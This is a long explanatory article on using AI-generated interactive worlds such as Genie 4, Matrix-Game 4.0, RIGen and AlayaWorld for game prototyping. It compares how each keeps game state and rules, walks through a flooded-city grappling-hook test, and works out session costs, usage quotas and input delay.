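A language model can also process the video and record events as text, as Gemini might do for Genie 4. A note such as "the player took the brass key" needs perhaps ten tokens, and the developer can store it for as long as they want. When the player reaches the door, the language model uses the stored notes to prompt the video model with what should happen.

A 雷峰网 article suggests having the video model keep track of recent movement and appearance, while a compact log records which objects exist, what happened to them and when. It also describes a possible conflict between the two, in which the log lists a door as shut but the model generates it open when the player returns. The system then has to determine whether somebody opened the door in the meantime, the log is out of date, or the generated image has drifted.

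Notes help more with remembering events than with keeping rules. For the enemy with 200 points of health, the language model has to detect that a shot hit, subtract 50 from the right number, and get the video model to show the result. A mistake at any of these steps spoils the outcome, and a language model's mistakes are harder to predict than those in a line of code.

### Predicting the state as well as the picture

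A model could also learn to predict the game state itself. For each moment, it would output a list of values, such as the player's stamina and the enemy's health, and then generate a frame to match. The model would still learn the rules, but a developer could read and check the values.

*From Pixels to States*, which Alaya Lab published in July 2026, argues for moving in this direction. Li, Meng and colleagues judge existing world models against the loop of a game engine. World models have become good at controls, explorable scenes and speed. They still have difficulty working out results from everything that has happened so far, keeping those results when they are off screen, and showing them at the right moment. All three tasks depend on the state, which most world models leave implicit in the picture.

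The time a sword stroke takes to land is one of the game's rules. A hit that registers the instant the player presses the key feels wrong, even though the player wants the camera to turn at once. Developers of world models can easily overlook this difference because they usually treat every delay as bad.

Li, Meng and colleagues sort existing models into three groups by where they store the state. Most store it only in the recent frames. In a second group, the network carries a compressed internal summary from step to step. This summary could in principle hold an ammunition count for hours after it was last visible. But the network learns the summary by predicting pictures, so the summary tends to be unreliable about facts that don't show, and a developer can't read its contents. Models in the third group write the state out in words or numbers. The closest example the researchers found in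 a game is AnimeGamer, which predicts values such as a character's stamina at each step, but those values don't control the picture.

They propose closing that gap by putting the written state inside the loop, updating the model's memory when the state changes, and timing visible results by the game's rules. They haven't built such a system, so there are no measurements of how well it would work.

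They have collected data for anyone who wants to try, by modifying the action game *Black Myth: Wukong* to record its own state and paying players of varying skill to fight its bosses. The data includes more than 90 hours of video at 30 frames per second. Each frame is paired with the player's inputs, the positions of the player and the boss, and their health, stamina, equipment and current moves. The team also removed the on-screen display, which makes the recordings harder and more useful training data than *DOOM* because a model can't read the boss's health off the screen.

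I find the diagnosis convincing, but the remedy requires recordings of a finished game, as the *DOOM* model did. A designer who has just invented a rule has no such recordings, and could write the rule in code in a few minutes.

### Leaving the rules in code

*Matrix-Game 4.0*, which Skywork AI and several universities released in October 2026, takes the more direct approach of managing the world's state with code. A small game engine applies the rules, and a neural network generates the picture. Earlier versions of Matrix-Game relied on the network for both.

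When a player presses a key, the engine updates the state and draws a crude version of the scene. The sky is black, the ground is a grey checkerboard, buildings are boxes, a tree is a cylinder with a sphere on top, and people are made of blocks. The engine also lists the visible objects and what is happening to them, and a template turns the list into a short description. The network then paints over the crude picture four frames at a time, using the description for details such as thatch or sandstone. It also receives up to three stored views of the same area, so that a wall looks the same when the player returns.

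The network's own window holds only the latest 80 frames, or a little over three seconds at 24 frames per second, and it doesn't include health or ammunition. The short window hardly affects the position of a castle, because the engine puts a castle-shaped group of boxes in the same place every time.

A language model that writes code can change a game's rules on request. In the published examples, it gave a shooter a shield that breaks after enough damage, a faster shotgun and a game-over condition. It turned a driving game into a time trial, then into a chase in which the player must catch another car and stay near it for five seconds. The game engine times those five seconds. A user could type a request for the same chase in Genie 4, but there would be no stored clock to time it.

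Zhang and colleagues measured their system at 83 frames per second at 480p on one Nvidia RTX 5090, an expensive graphics card for home PCs. The delay from key press to the first frame that shows its effect was 112 milliseconds. Delays for the four similar systems in their comparison ranged from about 517 milliseconds to about 10 seconds. The comparison somewhat favors their system, because three of the others work at a clearly higher resolution and the team estimated several of the delays from published processing times instead of measuring them.

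The version that runs at 83 frames per second also refines each group of frames in only one step. The picture tests used two steps, which lowers the speed to 57 frames per second. They covered three games: a shooter in a medieval castle, a shooter in an Egyptian desert and a city driving game. Each test ran for 40 seconds on recordings the network hadn't seen in training. Buildings, trees and vehicles appeared where the engine had put them, and the main character looked the same throughout.

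That result is based on looking at example frames. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how often the painted picture disagrees with the engine, which is the main risk in this design. For example, the network might paint a door on the side of a plain box, but the engine would still treat that side as solid wall. The player couldn't open the door, and even the designer might not know it was there.

The 40-second tests also replayed the crude pictures from recorded sessions, so they tested the painting and not live play. Forty seconds is a short time to judge whether a place keeps the same appearance, although the rules would hold for a session of any length.

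Training is a bigger obstacle for studios. Each game needs its own network, and the team trained its networks on pairs of videos that show the same session, once with boxes and once with full graphics in Unreal Engine. It recorded 1,712 hours of these pairs across four games. A studio that wants to use the network to avoid making detailed graphics would first have to make them for training. It could reuse someone else's graphics for a similar setting, but its game would then look like theirs.

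Other teams are trying to avoid this. Zhang and colleagues describe two systems. Code Video Model uses the crude picture to steer a ready-made video model and needs no further training. Programmable World Model gives the video model only 3D boxes that mark where each object goes. At least ten projects now divide the work between code and a video model, most of them from 2026. Many of the researchers who want generated worlds to have rules seem to have stopped expecting video prediction to provide them.

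### RIGen and enemies that react

RIGen, another system from October 2026, keeps less in code. It stores health, ammunition and whether each fighter is alive, but no map or positions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a world that acts on the player as well as responding to them, with enemies that choose their actions based on their own condition.

The system generates a fight in short chunks of video and sound. Before each chunk, a language model that can process images uses the last chunk and the player's inputs to predict what is about to happen, such as a shot hitting, and what the enemy will do. Coded rules then determine the consequences. A shot uses up a round whether or not it hits, a hit reduces health by a fixed amount, and an enemy whose health is low may switch from attacking to retreating. The system turns all this into a text instruction, from which the video model generates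 the next chunk. The language model then checks whether the events happened in the new video.

In one demonstration, the enemy starts with 200 points of health, each hit removes 50, and the player has eight rounds. If the team lowers the enemy's health at the start, the enemy falls. If it takes away most of the ammunition, the third shot doesn't fire. An injured enemy moves to the left and crouches behind cover. These are nearly ideal examples of the fourth ability, but they are selected.

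The main experiment is more informative because it is one of the few that measure whether a generated game gets an outcome right. Li, Zhang and colleagues prepared 100 fights in the open-source shooter *Xonotic*. The enemy should be alive at the end of 50 fights and dead at the end of the other 50. Another AI model judged whether each result visibly showed the enemy in the right condition, and unclear cases counted as failures. The team compared RIGen with weakened versions of itself and with two other game world models, SCOPE and LingBot-World 2.0.

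| System | Correct when the enemy should live | Correct when it should die | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 58% | 0% | 29% |
| RIGen | 90% | 72% | 81% |
| RIGen with no guidance about hits | 78% | 0% | 39% |
| RIGen with rules as text, not code | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| RIGen with rules applied after each chunk | 86% | 42% | 64% |
| RIGen without the check of the video | 88% | 64% | 76% |
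| RIGen given the correct events | 90% | 88% | 89% |

The column for enemies that should die matters most, since a model in which nobody ever dies can do well in the column for enemies that should survive. The two rival models received the correct outcome as text and still almost never showed a death. In one example, their enemies stay standing under repeated fire. This is evidence against the idea that a user can enforce a rule by describing it in the prompt. However, RIGen had an advantage over both models because it had trained on *Xonotic*, although not on the maps or enemies in the test.

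The weakened versions make a fairer comparison because they share the same video model. In the version with rules as text, the language model reads the rules and tracks health in its own notes. This version produced none of the deaths that should have happened, and it did no better overall than the version with no guidance about hits. The version with the rules in code and the other checks in place got 36 of the 50 deaths right. Some of that gain may come from the checks, which the text version lacked. The benefit of checking the video is less certain because it amounts to five fights out of 100.

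Even so, 72% is far too low for a game. In 14 of the 50 fights, the enemy should have been dead but didn't look dead. When the team supplied the correct events to rule out mistakes by the language model, the video model still failed to draw six of the 50 deaths.

When the video shows a different outcome from the one RIGen's rules predict, the system corrects its stored values to match the video. This is sensible, because a player who sees an enemy standing will expect it to shoot back. But it means that the video still determines whether a shot hit, and the code only records the result. In Matrix-Game 4.0, the engine determines whether a shot hit and the video is supposed to match, so a badly drawn frame can mislead the player but can't change the score.

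RIGen can't yet run in real time, and it handles only one opponent in one kind of game. Extending it to several opponents is a goal of the project, but each one will give the language model more to track.

### What Gemini's planning adds to Genie 4

Genie 4 with Gemini most resembles the version of RIGen that keeps its rules as text. Gemini's planning improves on a rolling window alone because it can put events in order. If Gemini keeps a record of earlier steps, it could also give Genie information about events that left the window long ago.

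Google hasn't published any test that shows Gemini making Genie 4 obey a rule. On its Genie 4 page, Google DeepMind promises "plausible cause-and-effect sequences", and the demonstrations do look plausible. But a plausible sequence can still break a game's rules, for example if a door opens for a player who has lost the key. 雷峰网 suggests that such a system could formally mark each event as under way, complete, failed or still to be confirmed, which would be a first step towards reliable rules.

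RIGen's result with text rules is the closest available evidence, and it is discouraging, but Gemini may do better. The experiment used InternVL3-8B, a small language model from 2025. Gemini 3.8 Flash is much more capable and can presumably subtract 50 from 200 four times correctly. It is harder to see whether a fast shot hit its target and to get the video model to show the result, and keeping better track of numbers helps with neither. Google could settle much of this by publishing the results of 50 attempts to open a locked door, with and without the key.

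Until then, a developer who wants a dependable score in a Genie 4 scene would have to keep it in separate code. For the ski run with floating coins, that code could add up the total without error, but another model would first have to judge from the video whether the skier had touched each coin.

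## What a developer can test in two minutes

A team testing an early idea can often do without a reliable score or a saved inventory. But a player needs long enough with the game to form an opinion, and Genie 4 stops after two minutes.

### Session limit, coherence and game length

A session lasts at most 120 seconds. 凤凰网科技, citing Google's documentation, reports that the picture is most coherent, and objects are most likely to persist, in the first 45 to 90 seconds. For the remaining 30 to 75 seconds of a full session, the world still responds but is less dependable. Users can't return to a session after it ends.

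Where a session falls in that range probably depends on what the user does. Movement and complex edits make drift worse, so a slow walk around one room may stay consistent longer than a fast flight over a city. A developer who plans to move a lot should do the important part of the test in the first 45 seconds.

Google DeepMind says Genie 4 can support a few minutes of continuous interaction, which is longer than the session limit Google sets. *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator*, a reporter's account of trying Project Genie, quotes Shlomi Fruchter of Google DeepMind on why the app opened with a 60-second limit. He said Google wanted to reach more users, and that during a session "there's a chip somewhere that's only yours". One such chip can serve at most 60 people an hour in one-minute sessions, 30 in two-minute sessions, and 20 in three-minute sessions.

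The supply of chips may also explain why Genie 4 has shorter sessions than Genie 3, which now allows three minutes. Genie 4 generates sound as well as video and works alongside Gemini, so each second probably takes more computing power. The longer limit is therefore poor evidence that Genie 3 keeps its worlds more consistent.

A stated time limit can also overstate how long a model works reliably. Genie 2 could in theory run for up to 60 seconds, but Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* notes that it often began to hallucinate much earlier, generating things that didn't belong in the scene.

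| Model | Longest session | How long the world stays coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | 60 seconds in theory | Up to a minute, often much less |
| Genie 3 in Project Genie (January 2026) | 60 seconds | A few minutes |
| Genie 3 in Project Genie (November 2026) | 3 minutes | A few minutes |
| Genie 4 (November 2026) | 2 minutes | Best in the first 45 to 90 seconds |

The last column is a rough guide, because it combines Google's descriptions with Engadget's and nobody measured the models in the same way.

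The length of a finished game is mostly irrelevant to a prototype. Jaime Griesemer, a designer of the shooter *Halo*, once described that game as about 30 seconds of fun that happened over and over again. A test of those 30 seconds would easily fit into a Genie 4 session. But Griesemer later explained that the other half of his point was to replay the 30 seconds in new places, with different weapons and against different enemies. That only works if the basic actions behave the same way each time.

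### What Google's testers did

刘 reports that the game developers among Google's trusted testers used Genie 4 to turn rough ideas into places they could explore. They tried visual styles, materials and interactions by describing them in ordinary language, before anyone wrote code for a game engine.

Film-makers in the group instead entered a simulated scene and kept changing the camera, lighting, dialogue and action to compare versions. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) lists early game prototypes and previsualization, the rough staging of a film scene before the shoot, among the uses Google proposes.

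The two-minute limit matters much less for film than for games. Most shots last seconds, and a director who finds a good camera angle can show the crew a recording. A game designer also needs to know how the scene responds to a player, and other people can't test that from a recording.

All of this feedback comes from Google, which chose the testers and decided what to pass on. 刘 names no studio or game, and no game developer seems to have published a detailed account of such a test under their own name. The feedback is reasonable evidence that game developers found a use for Genie 4, but weak evidence that it saved them time, because showing that would require a comparison with how long the same teams usually take to reject or approve an idea.

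The claim about visual style is the easiest to believe, because anyone can look at a generated street and decide whether they like it. The claim about interactions is harder to interpret. A tester might have watched a character open an umbrella and float off a roof, and found the idea charming. That is useful, but the tester still wouldn't know how far the umbrella should carry the player.

### A grappling hook in a flooded city

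Suppose a designer has an idea for a game set in a flooded city, where the player swings between cranes and rooftops on a grappling hook. Before having a programmer build a working hook, the designer wants to know whether anyone would enjoy being in this place.

The designer starts with a quick painting of the view from a hotel roof. The environment prompt adds office towers at dusk, a leaning construction crane, gulls, and waves slapping against glass, with no music. The character prompt describes a first-person view of two gloved hands holding a hook launcher. A designer who dislikes writing prompts can instead talk with a new Project Genie agent that helps users build custom worlds, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

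For the first 20 seconds, the designer only looks around, checking whether the crane is easy to find and whether the water seems far enough below to be frightening. This is the best part of the session, and it uses no edits.

Then the designer wants to swing. The keyboard and mouse move the character and the camera, but a grappling hook isn't a standard control, so the designer will probably have to ask for the swing with a text edit. At 40 words a minute, typing the 12-word sentence "fire the hook at the crane and swing to the far roof" takes 18 seconds, or 15% of the session, so it makes more sense to write it beforehand and paste it in. A team with API access could probably have a programmer attach the sentence to a key.

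If the edit works, the rope shoots out and carries the player over the water to the far roof. The designer sees the game's central action about 40 seconds into the session and can try it again towards another tower. At around 75 seconds, the designer turns back towards the hotel and finds that it has gained two floors. This would be a serious bug in a finished game, but the designer can ignore it here because the hotel isn't part of the test.

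A good time to try an edit that might spoil the scene, such as a storm or a sudden rise in the water level, is the last 30 seconds. That is the least dependable part of the session, so the designer loses little if the storm ruins the towers. gen-ai.news considers this kind of live editing one of the more practical additions because the user can change the world without generating it again.

One session is not enough, because a dull result may come from the idea or from an unlucky generation. Ten full sessions take 20 minutes of play. The designer could use the same painting for all ten, changing only the light so that five are at dusk and five in bright sunlight, and see whether they still prefer one lighting over the other.

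### What the designer can learn

The sessions should help the team judge mood. A written description of a drowned city doesn't settle whether it will look mournful or like a holiday resort. The team can also discover early that, for example, the artist imagined ruins while the writer imagined a place where people still live.

Scale is also worth testing. The designer can compare towers that rise four floors above the water with towers that rise forty, and notice when the drop starts to feel dangerous. The designer can only judge the impression, because a generated tower has no stored height to measure. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google recommends Genie 4 for visualizing spatial ideas, which is close to this use.

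The sessions can also show whether the player has a clear view of where to go next, which designers call a sight line. If fog hides the crane from the hotel roof, the player won't think of firing at it, and the artist may need to paint it yellow or put a light on top. The designer learns a principle, such as "each landing spot needs one bright target in view", because the exact positions of the towers are lost when the session ends.

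A developer can also learn from the sound. Constant wind might make the city feel lonely, or the waves might be loud enough to drown out a warning shout. Genie 4's audio is still unreliable, so an odd splash shouldn't count against the idea.

The most valuable result may be how people react. If four out of five ask for another turn, the team has a reason to build a working hook. If they all admire the scenery but stop playing, the team might have a good setting for a different game. Some of the enthusiasm will come from the novelty of a generated world, so the designer should show the same people a second, unrelated idea for comparison.

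### What the designer still needs an engine for

The sessions can't tell the designer how far apart to put the buildings. In a game engine, a programmer can work this out from the length of the rope. If the player starts with a taut rope 60 degrees from vertical and lets go at the lowest point of the swing, simple physics gives:

```
speed at release  = sqrt(2 × 9.8 × rope length × (1 − cos 60°))
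distance covered  = speed at release × sqrt(2 × drop ÷ 9.8)
```

With a 20-metre rope, the player is moving at 14 metres per second at release and lands about 14 metres further on if the next roof is 5 metres below the release point. A 15-metre rope reduces the distance to about 12 metres. The player can therefore cross a 13-metre gap only with the longer rope, and a level designer can fix this by changing a number.

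Genie 4 has no setting for rope length. The player might clear a wide canal in one session and fall short of a narrow one in the next. As in the pipette scene, a successful landing may also show only that the model followed the typed request, which says how the swing should end.

A developer can't test timing this way either. Much of the pleasure of a grappling hook comes from letting go at the right moment, but here the swing begins some time after the developer types a request.

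A two-minute session is too short to judge difficulty. A designer wants to know whether a beginner who misses half the jumps at the start misses only a tenth of them after an hour. Thirty sessions would add up to an hour, but players can't practise a jump that works differently in each session. If they improved, it might be because the later jumps happened to be easier.

The designer also can't save a good moment and return to it. A recording shows what happened, but nobody can start playing from the middle of it. Two players can't race each other across the rooftops either, because separate sessions would produce different cities.

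### Giving a second tester the same city

Playtests usually depend on several people playing the same thing. If three testers like the flooded city and two are bored, the designer wants to learn about the testers or the game from that difference, but with Genie 4 the two bored testers may have played a worse version of the city.

The designer can give every tester the same painting and text, so the sessions will start out similar. They diverge as soon as testers do different things. If one tester turns left and another turns right, the model generates a street for the first that the second never sees.

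Some image generators let the user fix the seed, the number that starts the model's random choices, so that the same request produces the same picture. A fixed seed would help less in an interactive world because two people never press the same keys in exactly the same frames, and each difference changes the recent video from which the model continues. To get an identical session, a developer would have to replay the first tester's inputs frame by frame with the same seed, on servers that repeat every calculation exactly, and the second tester could only watch.

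In an engine, two testers can also take different routes, but the city is the same for both. The hotel has the same number of floors, and the rope they fire is always 20 metres long.

For questions about mood and sound, a partial workaround is to show every tester the same recorded video and ask what kind of game they expect. A plain prototype in a game engine, with grey boxes for towers and a line for the rope, is better for testing the hook itself. It would look much worse than the Genie 4 version, but the designer could use it to measure jumps, save a position and give the same build to ten people.

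AI tools are also making that second kind of prototype easier to build. Indie Tooling's *Google's Pillowfort builds game prototypes you can export* (2026) describes a free, experimental browser tool from Google Labs. Pillowfort turns prompts and sketches into 2D and 3D prototypes that developers can export, though Google has opened it in only seven countries so far. It looks more suitable than Genie 4 for a designer who wants a second tester to start from the same file. The designer might sensibly use both, with Genie 4 for the look of the city and an exported prototype for the hook.

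### How AlayaWorld keeps a longer session together

Developers of rival systems are trying to make sessions longer, but their published durations are hard to compare. One developer may report how long a model can run before the picture loses coherence, while another may report how long a test lasted, as with the 40 seconds given for Matrix-Game 4.0.

*AlayaWorld*, a technical report released in July 2026 by the Chinese laboratory Alaya Lab, distinguishes consistency from stability. A world is consistent if a place looks the same when the player leaves and returns. It is stable if the picture stays good as the session goes on, even if the player only walks straight ahead. A model can have either quality without the other. For example, the flooded city might stay sharp for ten minutes while the hotel changes every time the player looks back at it.

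AlayaWorld is an open-source system built on LTX-2.3, an existing video model. For consistency, it keeps a 3D cache, a store of the places the player has already seen. The method works roughly like this:

1. The system estimates how far away each part of a frame is, and uses those distances to place the pixels in 3D space.
2. When the player moves, it draws the stored points from the new camera position. The result is a rough picture with holes where the player is seeing something for the first time.
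3. The video model uses the rough picture as a guide, fills the holes, repairs the errors and adds movement.

If the player swings away from the hotel and comes back, the video model starts from a rough view of the actual hotel, so it doesn't have to infer how many floors the hotel had. The model also receives a second, lighter signal that describes how the camera is moving.

The cache can restore a tower the player left long ago, but it mainly holds things that stand still. AlayaWorld therefore also compresses the recent frames into a short summary that includes information about motion, which helps a gull continue along its path.

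Stability requires other methods, because small errors add up as the model builds on its own output. AlayaWorld includes an error bank to counter this. In other work on long videos, developers collect the model's typical mistakes in an error bank and mix them into the training examples so that the model learns to recover from them. AlayaWorld's version presumably serves the same purpose.

The system can also change its text instruction between short chunks of video without regenerating what the player has already seen. Players can use this to cast spells, fight or summon monsters. A grappling hook would presumably work the same way, with a typed action that takes effect from the next chunk.

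The flooded city would be a hard test for the cache. Reflective surfaces make it difficult to estimate distance from a picture, and half of this city is water. The designer's rising flood could also cause trouble, since the stored views show the old waterline. The *AlayaWorld* report lists dynamic objects and dependence on estimated geometry as the main weaknesses of this kind of memory. The cache is still a sensible approach for the towers, where a player would notice changes most.

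### Would longer sessions be enough?

If Google raised Genie 4's limit to 20 minutes, the designer would gain little unless the world also stayed coherent for longer. Otherwise, the best part of the session would still end after 45 to 90 seconds, and the city could be changing in the background for the remaining 18-plus minutes.

If the hotel kept its floors for the full 20 minutes, the designer could learn things that two minutes can't show, such as whether the city becomes monotonous after the tenth rooftop or the water stops being frightening once the player has fallen in twice. The designer could also test a long, quiet journey between two districts. These gains matter most for games about exploration, where the place is most of the appeal.

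A developer could try more grappling-hook swings in a 20-minute session, but could not reliably predict the distance of any of them without a preset physical law that gives the same result for the same swing. AlayaWorld's developers describe full control as including actions that are "unbounded by preset physical laws", which is attractive for a player who wants to summon a monster but unsuitable for designing a grappling hook.

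Longer sessions wouldn't provide saving or multiplayer either. Google could add a way to pause and resume a session, but the model would have to restore whatever information the next frame depends on. Two players would still need a shared record of which of them reached the roof first.

Being able to restart from the same moment would probably help the designer of the flooded city more than a session ten times as long. With restarts, ten people could try the same swing from the same roof, even if each had only 30 seconds.

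## What a session costs and how quickly it responds

If ten people each tried the grappling hook for 30 seconds, the studio would pay for five minutes of Genie 4, or about $30 at Google's reported price for developers. A studio can afford this for a test, but a finished game would be very expensive to run at the same price. The delay after each key press matters much less in a test of mood than in a game.

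### The price of a second

Google charges developers for Genie 4 by the token. 凤凰网科技 reports a price of $17.50 per million tokens for video with stereo sound, at 240 tokens per frame. The rest is multiplication:

```
240 tokens × 24 frames            = 5,760 tokens per second
5,760 × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000        = $0.1008 per second
$0.1008 × 60                      = $6.05 per minute
$0.1008 × 120                     = $12.10 per full session
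$0.1008 × 3,600                   = $363 per hour
```

The user's input adds little to the cost of a session. Text and pictures cost $1.50 per million tokens, so a 500-word prompt with an opening picture should cost well under a cent.

Google Cloud's price list from late November indirectly supports these figures. It doesn't include Genie 4, but it lists Gemini Omni Flash, a version of the video generator that Genie 4 builds on, at the same prices for input and for video. Google's price page for the Gemini API converts Omni Flash's video price to about $0.10 a second.

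Omni Flash uses 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video with sound, 32 more than the figure reported for Genie 4. Google also charges 32 tokens for each second of audio input to Omni Flash, so the Genie 4 figure may leave out sound. Including sound would add about 7 cents to a full session.

Genie 4 and Omni Flash cost the same, which is a little surprising because Genie 4 has to respond to a player in real time, while Omni Flash can take longer to generate a clip. Google may have reused an existing price, so the price doesn't show what a session costs Google to run.

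### Fifty prototypes and one long game

Fifty two-minute prototypes cost a team about $605, roughly the same as 12 hours of a designer's time at $50 an hour. The sessions pay for themselves if they lead the team to drop one idea that a programmer would have spent two days building.

But if the team runs ten sessions per idea, as in the flooded city, testing all 50 ideas costs about $6,050. A studio with a budget in the millions can still afford that, but two friends making a game in their spare time may not want to spend that much.

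They might do better with an AI Ultra subscription, which includes Genie 4 in Project Genie. That plan cost $249.99 a month in the United States when Google launched it in 2025, about as much as 20 full sessions through the API. According to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, users may have to wait when demand is high, and then have 30 seconds to create their world, so it helps designers to write the prompt before joining the queue.

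If Google removed the session limit, a studio would pay about $7,260 to stream a 20-hour game to one player. At a price of $70, it would lose more than $7,000 on every customer who finished the game. Streaming the whole game to 100,000 customers would cost about $726 million, far more than almost any game costs to make.

A conventional game usually runs on the player's own machine, so another hour of play costs the publisher very little. With Genie 4, the studio pays for every second that each player spends in the game, even when the player is standing still. A prototype is affordable because a few people use it briefly. A public demo would cost more than a prototype but less than a full release. If a thousand visitors to a trade fair played for two minutes each, the studio would pay about $12,100.

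### How far the price would have to fall

If the studio could spend $10 of its $70 on streaming a 20-hour game, it would have 50 cents for each hour. Genie 4's price would have to fall by a factor of about 726 to fit that budget.

Google charges $12 per million tokens of video generated by Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 31% less than for the previous version. It also sells video from Veo, another family of generators, at several prices. Google's cheapest live video is an avatar that talks to the user through the Gemini Live API. The table gives prices for 720p video with sound, except for the avatar, whose price covers only the picture.

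| Model | Per second | Per hour | 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $1,440 | $28,800 |
| Genie 4 | $0.10 | $363 | $7,260 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | $0.07 | $250 | $5,000 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.05 | $180 | $3,600 |
| Live API avatar | $0.006 | $22 | $446 |

The avatar is the most interesting comparison because it also has to respond live, and it costs about one-sixteenth as much as Genie 4. Generating a talking figure is much easier, though, because it doesn't require a new landscape whenever the user turns around. Even at the avatar's price, running the 20-hour game would cost several times what the player paid for it. If each new version of Genie cut the price by 31%, Google would need 18 versions to reach 50 cents an hour.

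Researchers have saved more by changing the models themselves. The computation a diffusion model needs rises in proportion to the number of steps it takes to turn noise into a picture, as He and colleagues explain. One method in their survey trained the video model Wan to work in 6 steps instead of 48, an eightfold reduction, with competitive quality. Other methods need only one step.

Genie 4 probably already has much of this saving, because a model that took 48 steps would struggle to produce 24 frames a second. Google hasn't published how many steps Genie 4 takes. If it takes four, cutting them to one would make it at most four times cheaper, and the price would still have to fall by a factor of about 180.

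The rest would have to come from smaller networks, cheaper chips, several players sharing a chip, or a lower profit margin. That margin may be large. In *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, Fruchter said each Genie 3 session had a chip to itself. Cloud companies generally rented out a high-end AI chip for less than $15 an hour in 2025, so $363 would rent 24 of them for an hour. Genie 4 also has to run alongside Gemini, so it may well need more than one chip. But if it needs only a few, Google could cut the price severalfold without any technical advance.

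That still wouldn't be enough. One chip at $5 an hour costs $100 over 20 hours, which is more than the game sells for.

A studio could avoid renting hardware if the model ran on the player's own machine, as Matrix-Game 4.0 does. Its graphics card, the RTX 5090, draws up to 575 watts, so 20 hours of play would use up to 11.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $2 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The player would pay for the electricity and for the card, which is very expensive. Matrix-Game 4.0 also has an easier task than Genie 4, because it generates a smaller picture and leaves the layout and rules to a game engine. The best evidence that generated graphics could become affordable therefore comes from a design in which code controls the game's state.

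### Quotas and a bill that keeps running

Google's usage limits would rule out a public game even if Genie 4 cost nothing. 凤凰网科技 reports that Genie 4 has no free tier and that each paid tier limits simultaneous sessions and daily requests. The last column below assumes that each request starts one full session.

| Tier | Sessions at once | Requests per day | Most a team could spend in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
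| 1 | 2 | 50 | $605 |
| 2 | 5 | 250 | $3,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | $12,096 |

On Tier 3, an eleventh player has to wait until someone else stops playing. These limits suit a small team better than a game with even a modest audience.

A new customer may reach Google's billing cap before its request limit. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that reproduces Google's billing guide, listed a $250 cap for Tier 1 in June, before Genie 4 came out. If that cap still applies, a Tier 1 team would reach it after 20 full sessions and would have to move up a tier to complete its 50 prototypes. Google assigns tiers by payment history, so a studio that already pays for other Gemini models may start in a higher tier.

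If a tester closes the browser tab or loses the connection, Genie 4 doesn't stop generating immediately, and Google keeps charging. The developer's software has to end the session itself by calling `complete()` or `cancel()`.

If a tester closes the tab after 30 seconds, the studio has spent about $3 on video the tester watched. If nothing ends the session before the two-minute cap, the studio pays another $9 for video nobody watches. If this happened in all 50 sessions, the studio would waste about $450. The abandoned session presumably also takes up one of the two places on Tier 1 while it runs.

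The browser may stop running the web page's code when the tab closes, before that code can send `cancel()`. It is safer to have the studio's own server send the command as soon as it loses contact with the tester.

### The delay after a key press

凤凰网科技 reports that Genie 4 takes about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, or about 5 to 12 frames, to visibly respond to keyboard input on a fast network. It says a text edit takes 1 to 2 seconds, or 24 to 48 frames. 凤凰网科技 got these figures from the technology site Unite.AI, which cited Google's implementation guide.

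Genie 4 produces a frame every 42 milliseconds, but a player waits much longer to see the effect of a key press. The key press must first travel to a data centre, where the model generates a frame that responds to it. A server then compresses the frame and sends it back, and the player's device decodes and displays it. Several frames can be at different stages of this process at once, so the video looks smooth even though each frame reflects something the player did a moment ago.

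Some models add to the delay by generating frames in groups, as Matrix-Game 4.0 does with four at a time. At 24 frames per second, four frames last 167 milliseconds, and a key press that arrives just after the model has started a group has no effect until the next one. Google hasn't said whether Genie 4 works this way. Text edits probably take longer because Gemini has to interpret the instruction first.

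Response time also depends on the player's distance from the servers. According to the same report, the controls stutter noticeably once the network's round trip exceeds 150 milliseconds, and Google runs Genie 4 only in US data centres. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip takes at least 60 milliseconds between London and Virginia and at least 130 between Mumbai and Virginia. Actual times are longer because cables don't run in straight lines and home connections add delay. A British studio can probably use Genie 4 without much trouble, but an Indian studio's round trips may often exceed 150 milliseconds.

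Console games respond faster. Shooters that run at 60 frames per second often respond in 40 to 90 milliseconds. Slower games take longer. In 2019, Digital Foundry, which tests games and hardware, measured about 145 milliseconds for *Assassin's Creed Odyssey* on an Xbox One X and about 166 milliseconds on Stadia, Google's former cloud gaming service, which ran games in a data centre and streamed the picture.

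Genie 4's response time ranges from slightly longer than that cloud game's to three times as long. Small differences between these figures mean little, because testers don't all measure the delay between the same two points. The delay isn't inherent in generated video, since Matrix-Game 4.0 responds in 112 milliseconds when it runs on a local graphics card.

### Which games can tolerate the delay

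The character on the 20-metre grappling rope moves at 14 metres per second at the bottom of the swing. With Genie 4's reported delay, the character would travel another 2.8 to 7 metres after the player presses the key to let go, before the release appears on screen. The delay also makes looking around awkward. If a player turns at 90 degrees per second and releases the control when the crane is in the middle of the screen, the view will turn another 18 to 45 degrees.

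People can get used to a constant delay by pressing the key early. Many rhythm games, in which players press buttons in time with music, have a setting that corrects for a constant delay, but it wouldn't help much if the delay varied between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds. At 120 beats per minute, the beats are half a second apart, so the slowest responses would arrive on the next beat. Fighting games are also poorly suited to Genie 4 because they often give a player less than half a second to see an attack and block it, and people need about a quarter of a second just to react.

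Players tolerate delay best in turn-based games. Few mind if a chess piece takes half a second to start moving. But chess, card games and turn-based tactics also depend on exact rules and stored facts, which Genie 4 can't guarantee. Its memory is therefore least adequate for some of the games where its delay is acceptable.

AI-generated worlds are better suited to slow exploration and conversation. A player who is walking through a museum or questioning a suspect can tolerate a pause, and a small change in the wallpaper may not spoil the scene.

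The delay for text edits is acceptable when the user is directing the scene, such as by calling up a storm or adding a whale, but it is too long for an attack or a jump. If the designer of the flooded city binds the text command for the rope swing to a key, the rope will still fire a second or two after each press.

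## Whether a generated scene can become part of a finished game

If a studio uses Genie 4 only to plan a game and doesn't release the generated scene itself, the price and the delay matter less, and the question becomes how much of the scene it can reuse in the finished game.

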